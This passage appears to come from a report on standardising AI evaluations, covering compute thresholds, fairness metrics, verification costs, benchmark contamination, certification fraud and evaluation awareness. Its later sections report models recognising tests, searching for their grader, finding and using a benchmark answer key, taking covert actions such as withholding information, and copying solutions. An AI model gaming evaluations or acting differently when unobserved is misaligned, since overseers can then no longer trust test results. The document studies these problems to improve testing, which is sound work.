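Writing the first rulebook is expensive because its concepts and vocabulary must be developed before the rules can be drafted, and disagreement slows this work. Maintaining it also costs money, since each new rule has to fit with the existing ones. Kimble reports Cohendet and Steinmueller's argument that the investment yields increasing returns when the subject is stable, but probably only constant returns when it depends on shifting social interactions. AI systems change often enough to make maintenance a large part of the total cost.

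Kimble also doubts that anyone can separate the knowledge that should be written down from the knowledge that should be left alone. Polanyi thought that explicit knowledge always rests on tacit knowledge. Even a map means nothing to someone who doesn't know how to read it. A rulebook meant to explain everything would need a second rulebook to explain the first. In practice, recording knowledge can also leave out important parts of it. In its early efforts to record employees' knowledge, Xerox captured how it thought people did their work and missed things they had learned on the job that later turned out to be vital.

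This objection is less damaging to technical standards than it sounds. A standard has to work for competent strangers, who already have much of the tacit knowledge they need. A test method can require two physicians to grade each answer without explaining medicine, and accreditation gives the reader some assurance that the laboratory knows how to choose and supervise them. The drawback is that fewer people can apply a standard that relies on such knowledge.

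New tools can also change what people can express. Bartholomaei notes that police help witnesses reconstruct a face by having them choose among pictures of noses, mouths and other features. This gives the police a usable likeness, even though the witness still can't describe the face from scratch.

The practical way to distinguish knowledge that hasn't been written down from knowledge that can't be is to keep redrafting the standard and check whether strangers using it match the experts more often. Suppose physicians agree on 90 of the 100 triage cases. Strangers using the first draft reach the physicians' verdict in 55 of those 90, and later drafts raise this to 70 and then 82. Most of the missing knowledge just hadn't been written down. If three more drafts instead raise the number only from 55 to 57, the rest may be tacit, or it may need a more skilled drafter.

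The committee can't tell which from this experiment, but it may not need to. In the cost model, extra detail was worth far more in a large market than in a small one. So the same nurse's knowledge could be worth writing down in one market but not in another, as one would expect from Cowan and colleagues' argument.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

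*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

For each token of training text, training takes about two operations per parameter (weight) to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just below 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties.

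An auditor can also check the figure from the hardware. If the developer used 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and kept them 40% busy, the training run should have taken about 26 days. If electricity bills and job logs show 60 days, the developer would need to explain the difference. Outsiders can't do this check without the developer's records, so access remains a problem, but two auditors with the same records should get nearly the same answer.

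The committee writing a standard still has to settle some details. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by all of them would overstate the compute. The committee also has to decide whether to count abandoned runs, or the compute another model used to generate training text. People may argue about these choices, but once the committee has made them, anyone can follow them.

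Competent strangers will therefore agree on a model's training compute, but they won't learn from it how dangerous the model is. If the same developer had used 17 trillion tokens, the total would have been 1.02 × 10²⁵, and there is no reason to expect 13% more training to change the risk suddenly. A smaller model trained for biology might be more dangerous than a larger one trained for customer service.

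Training compute also stays the same when people find better ways to use a model. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, but its training compute was the same each time. Better training methods also make a fixed compute threshold less meaningful each year. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years, and would fall below the EU's threshold without being any weaker.

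The threshold is still a reasonable way for a regulator with limited staff to decide which models to look at first. It takes little effort to check, like the colour Barzel's shoppers use to judge apples.

### Security controls

Security controls are the measures a company takes to keep intruders out. A standard might require staff to use a hardware key before opening a model's weights, a second person to approve every copy, and engineers to install urgent software fixes within 14 days. Each of these leaves a record, and two auditors who examine the same logs will usually agree on whether the company complied. The standard's writers can also list most of the places where the rules apply, because a company has a finite number of servers and employees.

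Controls can therefore largely be written into a standard, but security itself cannot. Records can show that nobody has been caught breaking in, but not that a break-in is impossible. An auditor could have ticked nearly every box on a checklist for the British payment terminals, even though their designers had combined sound protections badly.

A better standard also states prominently what kind of attacker the controls should stop, since buyers can easily misread a certificate like the one for Windows 2000. The attacker might be a dishonest employee with ordinary access, or a criminal group with a million dollars and six months. Auditors then at least know what they are judging, but they still need someone to try to break in. A standard can set how long that tester works and what access they have, but it can't list the ideas they should come up with, because much of their skill is tacit.

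### Robustness

A robust system keeps working when its inputs change in ways that shouldn't matter. A triage assistant should recognise a heart attack even if the patient misspells "chest" or mentions the pain last. A committee can write a good test for a list of such changes. Applying ten kinds of change, each at three strengths, to 30 medical scenarios takes 900 test runs.

But frightened patients misspell words, leave things out and write in a second language at the same time. Testing every pair of disturbances takes 12,150 runs. Testing every combination, with each disturbance absent or at one of the three strengths, takes about 31 million.

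Testers can instead draw combinations at random. As before, 30,000 independent cases without a failure would suggest a failure rate below one in 10,000, but only for cases drawn in the same way from the scenarios and disturbances on the list. If nobody on the committee thought of patients who paste in an automatic transcript of a phone call, even a larger sample wouldn't include them.

The result also means less when someone is looking for failures on purpose. At that rate, someone who sends 100,000 random messages should expect about ten failures, and a clever person will find more by choosing messages deliberately.

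A committee can therefore standardise the claim that a system withstood a stated set of disturbances, but not the claim that it is robust to everything. Readers of a certificate can easily miss the difference, so the list of disturbances probably belongs on the front page rather than in an annex.

### Fairness and the arithmetic of error rates

Fairness is hard to write into a standard, starting with its definition. Suppose a triage assistant serves 1,000 patients in each of two districts, North and South. Half of the patients in North have a real emergency, compared with a fifth in South, where the population is younger.

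| | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with an emergency | 500 | 200 |
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 400 | 160 |
| Emergencies missed | 100 | 40 |
| Other patients sent to hospital needlessly | 100 | 40 |
| Precision: share of those sent who needed to go | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate: share of emergencies missed | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate: share of other patients sent needlessly | 20% | 5% |

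The assistant looks fair by two measures. When it sends someone to hospital, it is right equally often in both districts, and it misses the same share of emergencies in each. But a patient without an emergency is four times as likely to make an unnecessary trip in North as in South, and perhaps pay for it.

Better engineering within these limits won't remove the difference. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the relation between the four quantities, where *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that really has the condition:

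*false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)*

With a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20%, the false-positive rate is 0.2 × *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate. At a base rate of 50%, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1, so the false-positive rate is 20%. At a base rate of 20%, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.25, so the false-positive rate falls to 5%.

The vendor can equalise the false-positive rates only by giving up something else. If it raises South's false-positive rate to 20% and leaves the miss rates alone, 160 patients there make needless trips, and precision in South falls to 50%. If it lowers North's rate to 5% and keeps precision at 80%, the assistant has to miss 80% of North's emergencies. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the assistant never sends anyone needlessly, but a vendor can't count on either.

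Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica had called it biased because black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high score was equally accurate for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis argued for calibration, meaning that a given score should indicate the same chance of reoffending in each group.

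Both sides' figures were roughly right. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, any cutoff that made high scores equally accurate for both groups had to produce different error rates. At such a cutoff, even if COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

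The base rates themselves may be unreliable. Courts know only about the offences that come to official attention, so if police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate will rise even if its behaviour is the same. An outsider who observes the indicator may then be measuring police attention rather than offending.

A standard on bias therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters, or let each vendor choose. Letting vendors choose encourages them to pick a flattering measure, as with bias benchmarks. If the committee chooses, competent strangers can apply the text and reach the same result, but people who preferred another definition will say the standard measures the wrong thing. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A committee can use the formula only to work out what each choice would sacrifice.

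### Why European courts decide by context

European judges have largely avoided making this choice for all cases. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) reviews how the EU's Court of Justice and national courts handle discrimination, and calls their approach "contextual equality". The legislation is deliberately general and sets no fixed limit on how large a difference between groups may be, because how serious a difference is depends on the harm, who suffers it and the country's history.

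Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. To identify it, a court has to decide whom to compare. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and 300 of the men and 100 of the women meet the minimum qualifications. A hiring program shortlists 60 men and 20 women. It has shortlisted 10% of the men and 5% of the women who applied, but 20% of both the qualified men and the qualified women.

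A standard could specify either comparison, but each would be wrong in some cases. Comparing only qualified applicants seems sensible if the qualifications are necessary for the work. But if a woman claims that the employer chose unnecessary qualifications that keep women out, that comparison assumes the very thing she disputes. Wachter and colleagues add that for a job advertised online by a company such as Amazon, someone could argue for comparing everyone in the world who might have seen the advertisement.

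The cases that reach the Court involve similar judgements, such as whether therapists and pharmacists do equal work, or whether part-time workers are comparable to full-time ones. In *Maniero*, a man with a law degree from outside the EU challenged a scholarship open only to people who had passed a German state examination. The Court found no ethnic discrimination, because the people the rule excluded didn't belong mainly to any particular ethnic group.

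In *Parris*, a man argued that a pension rule disadvantaged him through the combination of his age and his sexual orientation. The Court held that a rule that doesn't discriminate on either ground alone can't discriminate through the combination. Critics think this leaves some people unprotected. A program that checked each characteristic separately would follow the judgement, but it could miss a system that treats black women badly while treating women and black people well on average.

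Protected groups differ between EU member states. Some countries' laws protect Scientology as a religion, while others do not. A European test for religious bias would have to ignore that difference or have several national versions.

Wachter and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, but they see two problems when a computer program makes the decisions. People often notice discrimination because something feels wrong, but someone who never sees a job advertisement has no reason to suspect it. And if the law doesn't specify which measure to use, a company that wants to discriminate can choose the one that makes it look best.

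They propose standardising some of the evidence and leaving the verdict to the judge. Their statistic, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of rejected people with its share of successful people, among people who are alike in some relevant way. In the hiring example, women make up 25% of the shortlist and 41% of all rejected applicants. Among qualified applicants, they make up 25% of both the shortlisted and the rejected. Two laboratories with the same data would get the same figures, but a judge would still have to decide whether the qualifications were a fair basis for comparison.

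### Checking what nobody can specify

People can sometimes recognise a good answer without being able to say how to produce one. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory on this difference in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Older kinds of automation required someone to spell out the task. With AI, they argue, someone only needs to be able to check the result at an acceptable cost, even if a full specification would be impossibly expensive. Their examples are protein structures and mathematical proofs.

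In their model, a company can safely automate a task if and only if the machine does it for less than a human's wage and the cost of checking is below the checking budget. They define the checking cost as:

*cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience*

The feedback delay is the time until the correct answer is known, and experience measures how well an expert can judge without waiting for it. For a reviewer who earns $100 an hour and has an experience of 5 on some suitable scale, checking a piece of code costs 33 cents if a software test shows within a minute whether it works. Checking triage advice costs $960 if the patient's condition becomes clear after 48 hours. Checking a hiring decision costs about $175,000 if it takes a year to learn whether the new employee was a good choice. With a budget of $1,000 for each check, only the hiring decision is too expensive to verify.

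More experience makes reviewers faster but doesn't necessarily make each check cheaper. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, a reviewer with twice the experience who works twice as fast costs about 41% more per check.

The ranking is plausible, but the dollar amounts are harder to defend. A hospital can read the patient's record a month later, which might take six minutes and cost $10, instead of paying a physician to wait for 48 hours. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay because the checker is responsible for the outcome during that time. In that case the cost should depend on how bad the outcome could be, but the formula gives $960 for both a sprained ankle and a stroke.

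They put liability into the budget instead, since a company that has to pay for failures will spend more on preventing them. If a new law raises the hospital's budget from $500 to $1,000, the triage task goes from counting as unsafe to counting as safe, although neither the assistant nor the check has changed. A program that suggests recipes counts as unsafe if a suggestion is worth 10 cents and takes 33 cents to check, even though a bad one would only ruin a meal. The condition makes more sense as a prediction of whether a company would find checking worthwhile than as a test of whether the task is safe.

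The formula also assumes that the truth becomes clear with time. If a patient stays at home on the assistant's advice and recovers, the advice may have been good or the patient may have been lucky, and waiting longer will not show which.

The proof and the triage answer differ in how precisely the criteria for judging them have been written down, which matters for a standard but isn't a distinction the theory makes. Nobody can write down a method for finding every proof, but mathematicians have written the rules for a valid one so precisely that a computer can apply them. This suits an outcome-based standard very well, because the standard can specify the property without specifying how to achieve it. A physician who sees at once that a triage answer is bad may be using knowledge that nobody has written down. Her check takes her own hospital little effort, but another hospital has to trust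 her or have its own physician look, and the Sydney results suggest that the second physician might disagree.

A standard may be unnecessary where everyone can check a system cheaply. If each of the 40 relying parties in the cost model could check a system for $2,000, the same as the cost of reading a certificate, 400 separate checks would cost $0.8 million, compared with $6.8 million for the standard.

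Checking one answer doesn't verify the system that produced it. A mathematician who has verified a proof can rely on the theorem from then on, but a physician who has approved an AI assistant's triage advice today knows little about the advice it will give tomorrow. If the assistant answers 100,000 patients a year and each check costs $10, checking everything costs $1 million a year. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to check samples instead as the volume of AI output grows, because the supply of experienced people can't grow as fast. A standard can help companies decide how many answers to check and how to choose them.

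Companies will also be tempted to have one AI system check another. If an assistant gives patients wrong advice in 10% of cases and an independent checker overlooks a tenth of the errors, 1% of patients still get wrong advice. If the checker learned from similar data and overlooks half of the errors, 5% do. Checking costs the same in both cases, so the difference won't appear in a company's accounts. Catalini and colleagues warn that such shared blind spots create false confidence, though their model is theoretical and they don't estimate how common the blind spots are.

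A hospital may not be able to buy advice the way it buys bandages, even if the advice can be checked cheaply and accurately. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) separates the cost of verifying an output from whether someone else can take responsibility for it. An accounting firm might buy a service that extracts figures from documents but still sign the audit itself. A hospital may likewise need a clinician to answer for the assistant's advice even after the vendor has passed every test, and that clinician will want to see more than the certificate.

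## What happens when developers or models adapt to the test

An indicator that testers measure in place of the property they care about is called a proxy. Even a well-chosen proxy may stop reflecting that property once passing the test is worth money. For example, the error rate on 100 published vignettes is a proxy for how well a triage assistant advises patients, but a vendor can lower it without giving any patient better advice. A clinician who has to answer for the assistant's advice therefore has good reason to ask how the vendor prepared for the tests it passed.

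The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. Central banks had found statistical relationships that looked stable, but these tended to break down when the banks relied on them to control the economy. People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any measure that becomes a target. The law describes a tendency, so a proxy may keep some of its value. Barzel's reddened apples, for example, were still a little tastier on average. How much value a proxy loses depends on how hard it is to raise the score without improving the property, and on how large the reward is for a higher score.

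A shared standard gives vendors more reason to game the test, because one good score can win many customers. Suppose each hospital that buys a triage assistant is worth $100,000 to the vendor, and learning to pass one particular test without improving the product costs $500,000. If 40 hospitals each use their own test, gaming any one of them loses money, but if all 40 rely on the same test, passing it is worth $4 million. Gaming the shared test also misleads all 40 hospitals at once, while separate tests would have to be gamed one at a time.

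### Rewarding the part that can be measured

Even an honest vendor may neglect what the test leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper on how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

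Suppose a vendor's engineers can improve a triage assistant's performance on the published vignettes, which hospitals can measure, or its understanding of rambling messages from frightened patients, which hospitals can't. Spending *a* months on the vignettes gives patients 10 × √*a* points of benefit, and spending *b* months on the messages gives them 10 × √*b*. For a flat fee, the engineers will work eight months and willingly divide the time as the hospitals prefer. They will work ten months if the extra work earns a bonus.

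| What hospitals reward | Months on vignettes | Months on messages | Benefit to patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither (flat fee) | 4 | 4 | 40.0 |
| Vignettes only | 10 | 0 | 31.6 |
| Both equally, if they could measure both | 5 | 5 | 44.7 |

Rewarding only the vignettes gets two more months of work out of the engineers but leaves patients about a fifth worse off. A smaller bonus would cause the same shift, because the engineers find both kinds of work equally tiring and lose money on every month they don't spend on vignettes. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer can't measure an important task, it may be best to reward the measurable one weakly or not at all. Their argument depends on the tasks competing for the same time. If practising on vignettes also made the assistant better at understanding messages, rewarding the vignettes would do less harm.

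A pass mark can also do less harm than a ranking. If four months of work on vignettes is enough to pass, the engineers can spend the other four on messages, and patients get the full benefit of 40 points. If the committee raises the pass mark so that passing takes seven of the eight months, the benefit falls to 36.5 points. A stricter pass mark can therefore make the product worse, even if every vendor meets it honestly.

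### Two coding tests that lost their value

Models can adapt to a test even when their developers don't aim at it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of each problem and the code from before it was fixed, and it succeeds if its fix passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, and developers soon reported their scores on it with every model release.

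In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. Many developers train their models on public code, including the projects the problems came from. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and find out what they had memorized. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required an option that the description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning correctly named the software version that introduced the option.

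The tests also had faults. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4%. Some tests required a detail the model had no way to know, such as the name of a function, and others checked for features missing from the problem description. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked out problems its model often failed. But the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

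OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it was moving its public dashboard to that test too. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. If that is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 75 broken tasks, through luck, memory or tests that accepted incomplete work.

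OpenAI ran both audits, and it competes on these benchmarks. It chose which problems to examine and used its own model to question its rivals' models. But the audits found fault with a benchmark OpenAI had built and another it had recommended, so they weren't obviously self-serving. They also have some outside support. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. METR counts this kind of shortcut as cheating.

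### A valid certificate and the wrong silicone

A company can also satisfy its auditors while selling something they never examined. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold its breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. EU law required a notified body to approve its quality system, and in 1997 PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP kept its certificate.

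In March 2010, after a rise in reports of ruptured implants, French inspectors found that PIP had been using industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff had hidden the evidence before TÜV's visits. A French court convicted him of aggravated fraud in 2013.

The law required TÜV to audit the quality system, examine the design documents and make periodic visits. It allowed but did not require TÜV to arrive unannounced and test products. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

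The EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The Court left liability to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June. French courts disagreed with one another. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

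Like the factories in Gujarat, PIP had chosen and paid its own certifier, but the investigations didn't show that TÜV knew about the fraud. The certificate covered a quality system and a design on paper, while surgeons and patients needed to know what was inside the implant. It gave them false assurance, which means that a passed check made them more confident than the product's real condition justified.

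EU medical-device law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the products. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows a notified body to run extra tests during its periodic audits of a provider's quality system but doesn't require them. An AI vendor could give the auditor one version of a model and its customers another under the same name, without having to hide any physical materials.

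### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. None of the three implies that the model is conscious.

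Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognize tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Overall, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. On transcripts of agents at work, the best model scored 0.95.

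A newer study, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), used 746 more recent transcripts and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The transcripts and questions differ from Needham and colleagues', so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't by itself show progress. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 labelled transcripts from two benchmarks as tests at least 89% of the time when asked about their origin, but at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind them.

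Models also bring up the possibility of a test without anyone asking. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a study that Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, published with OpenAI in September 2025. The two organisations compared early and late versions of an experimental OpenAI model from a single training run meant to improve its abilities. The early version reasoned about being evaluated in 2% of cases, and the late version did so in 20.6%. The later version also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. OpenAI has since found that similar reasoning increased during this kind of training in o3 and newer models.

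A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes the activity and another tries to reconstruct it from the description, so that training can reward accurate descriptions. The descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, and 16% of the time in a test for destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The figure for real conversations was under 1%.

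Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose weights are public. A simple statistical measure of the models' internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of awareness. The internal measure also poorly predicted which responses would mention a test, in most cases doing no better than a random measure. Auditors could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether they measured internal activity or checked the responses.

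### How much recognition changes the score

In their joint study, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited models' written reasoning to test whether recognising an evaluation changed the models' behaviour. Removing thoughts about being evaluated led the models to take more covert actions, such as withholding information they should have reported, while inserting such thoughts led them to take fewer. Training against covert actions had cut their rate in o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but some of this training also at least doubled how often models reasoned about being evaluated. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

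Other experiments suggest a smaller effect. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a sentence about a safety test in a model's reasoning raised refusals by 3.94 percentage points, while one about a capabilities test raised them by 0.77 points, which could be chance. Heidari and colleagues also cite a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that found only a limited effect on behaviour.

The error in a score depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much it then changes its behaviour. If a model recognises 26% of the test cases and refuses harmful requests 4 points more often when it does, its measured refusal rate is only about 1 point too high. The error could be much larger for deception. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that schemes in 5% of tests, where the limit is 10%. If it schemes 20 points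 more often in real use, its true rate is 25%, so it passes the test despite exceeding the limit.

Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests. The 30,000 clean runs would establish a failure rate below one in 10,000 only for situations the model treats like the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that an average score can hide the difference between behavior in test-like and realistic cases, even when half the cases are realistic. A model that behaves well in every test-like case and badly in every realistic one scores 50%, as does a model that behaves well half the time in both. To distinguish the two models, testers have to report results for each kind of case separately.

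### Do standards make tests easier to recognise?

Models may recognise a standard test more easily because its questions appear online, every laboratory uses the same format, and the standard explains what evaluators look for. All of this can become training data. A published standard for safety tests describes how evaluations are designed, and Heidari and colleagues cite Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who found that models score as safer after training on documents of this kind.

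Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a public benchmark of difficult web research questions, according to a March 2026 Anthropic report recounted by Vishwarupe and colleagues. It guessed that a question came from a benchmark because the question was unusually specific and had many conditions. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. The experimental OpenAI model that Hobbhahn describes often said that it remembered tasks, and sometimes named the research group it thought had written them.

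Broader measurements are consistent with this explanation. Three of the newest models in Li and colleagues' study labelled transcripts from selected well-known benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time on average. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 also correctly identified current safety tests, which suggests that the model already represents these tests as artificial.

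None of these studies isolates the effect of standardisation. Both public and private tests can look artificial or resemble ordinary work. A direct experiment would present the same 200 medical cases in one standard format and in ten different formats, then compare how often models recognise each version as a test. It is plausible but unproven that uniform tests are easier to recognise.

### Who checks the test

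A shared test makes each system cheaper to check, but people also have to check the test itself. Checking 1,699 of the original SWE-bench problems three times each took at least 5,097 reviews, and a later audit of 138 of them took at least 828 more. If a two-hour review costs $200, the first audit cost about $1 million and the second about $170,000. The second audit also used AI agents to inspect tasks, which should make this work cheaper, although the agents found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did.

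If a standard needed $1.2 million of such work every year, it would still save the market with 10 developers and 40 relying parties $15 million a year, down from $16.2 million. In the market with 5 developers and 10 relying parties, the standard saved only $0.9 million a year before the cost of checking the test, so it would now lose $0.3 million a year.

Each user may wait for somebody else to pay for this work, as with Kindleberger's public goods. OpenAI paid for its audits because it relies on coding scores when making safety and release decisions. A small triage benchmark might have no user with both the money and a reason to audit it.

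### Making a test harder to learn

Keeping test questions secret, as MLCommons does for its official AILuminate test, helps prevent models from memorising the answers. But engineers found faults in SWE-bench only because they could read the problems. If a secret test rejects correct answers, vendors may complain without being able to prove it. The questions may also leak to any developer whose servers process them, unless a contract prevents the developer from keeping them. OpenAI recommends having experts write new tests privately, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

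Regularly replacing the questions limits the damage from leaks but makes scores from different years harder to compare. Testers can run an unchanged reference system on both editions to check whether the new one is harder. If that system scores 85% on the old edition and 79% on the new one, the new edition appears to be 6 points harder. But with 400 questions in each edition, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so a hospital couldn't tell whether an assistant that fell from 84% to 80% had become worse.

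New questions in an old format may still look like a test to a model. The UK's AI Security Institute has therefore built a tool that simulates realistic conditions of use. According to Hobbhahn, good tests now take much longer to build because evaluators also have to make the situation convincing to the model. One of OpenAI's o4-mini models did not accept that the successor described in a test was real, so the evaluators had to change the whole scenario. Adapting each test to what a particular model accepts as real may produce more natural behaviour, but it means that evaluators no longer give every model the same test.

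Unannounced checks can reveal whether customers get the same product the auditor tested. An evaluator could buy an ordinary subscription to a triage assistant and send it test cases written as patient messages. But thousands of messages about strokes from one account would look suspicious, and a customer can't examine the developer's records or switch off the assistant's safeguards. The vendor may also update the assistant between checks, so results from different dates may describe different versions.

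A developer can make a test more realistic by taking real conversations and having a new model write the last reply. But Li and colleagues found that such transcripts kept traces of the model that had written the earlier replies, which affected how much the transcripts seemed like tests. Real conversations also differ between vendors, so an assistant used mostly by children's hospitals could look worse than one used by healthy young adults only because its cases were harder.

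Evidence from inside a model can reveal signs that it may recognize a test, even when its answers don't. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need more access to models' internals because evaluation awareness weakens tests that rely only on answers. In an experiment with a model that Anthropic had deliberately given a hidden motive, auditors using Anthropic's translation method identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with only other tools.

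At least 85% of attempts still fail. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and that the method is too expensive for large-scale monitoring. The descriptions also offer little help in comparing developers, because a 26% recognition rate from Anthropic's method isn't comparable to 26% from another company's. If developers then train models until the warning signs disappear, they may only hide the problem. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy could make evaluation awareness less visible without reducing it.

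Reports of real incidents avoid the problem of test recognition. Reports of ruptures helped expose PIP, but only after many women had received the implants. Incident figures are also hard to compare. If one vendor reports 8 serious errors in a million conversations and another reports 2 in 100,000, the second vendor's rate seems 2.5 times as high. But with only two errors, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per 100,000, a range that includes the first vendor's 0.8. A vendor that encourages patients to report mistakes may also look worse than one that makes complaining difficult.

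A committee can keep results partly comparable by using a fixed public test alongside a secret one that changes every year. If an assistant scores 95% on the public questions and 80% on equally difficult secret ones, the gap suggests that it has adapted to the public test. The committee would need evidence that the two sets are equally difficult, such as similar scores from an older system whose training ended before either set existed. A small gap would still be evidence only against memorised answers, because a model that recognises both sets as tests could behave equally well on each.

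## Standardising the procedure when the property cannot be codified

If no test can show that a system is safe, a standards committee can still specify how people should decide whether to use it. In criminal courts, rules of procedure settle who sits on the jury, what evidence it may hear and when each side speaks, but the jury decides whether the defendant is guilty. A procedural standard for AI would specify who assesses the system, what evidence they see, how they set out their reasoning and what they report, but leave the decision to them.

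Such a standard still lowers some of the five costs of a check. Access is easier to arrange when the developer and the judges start from agreed terms, such as those in AEF-1, instead of negotiating a contract from scratch. Reports with the same headings take less work to write and compare. Disputes are easier to settle because the parties have agreed in advance who decides. A list of topics also helps a little in deciding what to check.

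Testing costs at least as much as before, because someone has to gather evidence about each system and the judges may want more of it than a fixed test would produce. Monitoring is one source of this evidence, and OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Interpretation may also cost more, because the reader gets an argument instead of a grade.

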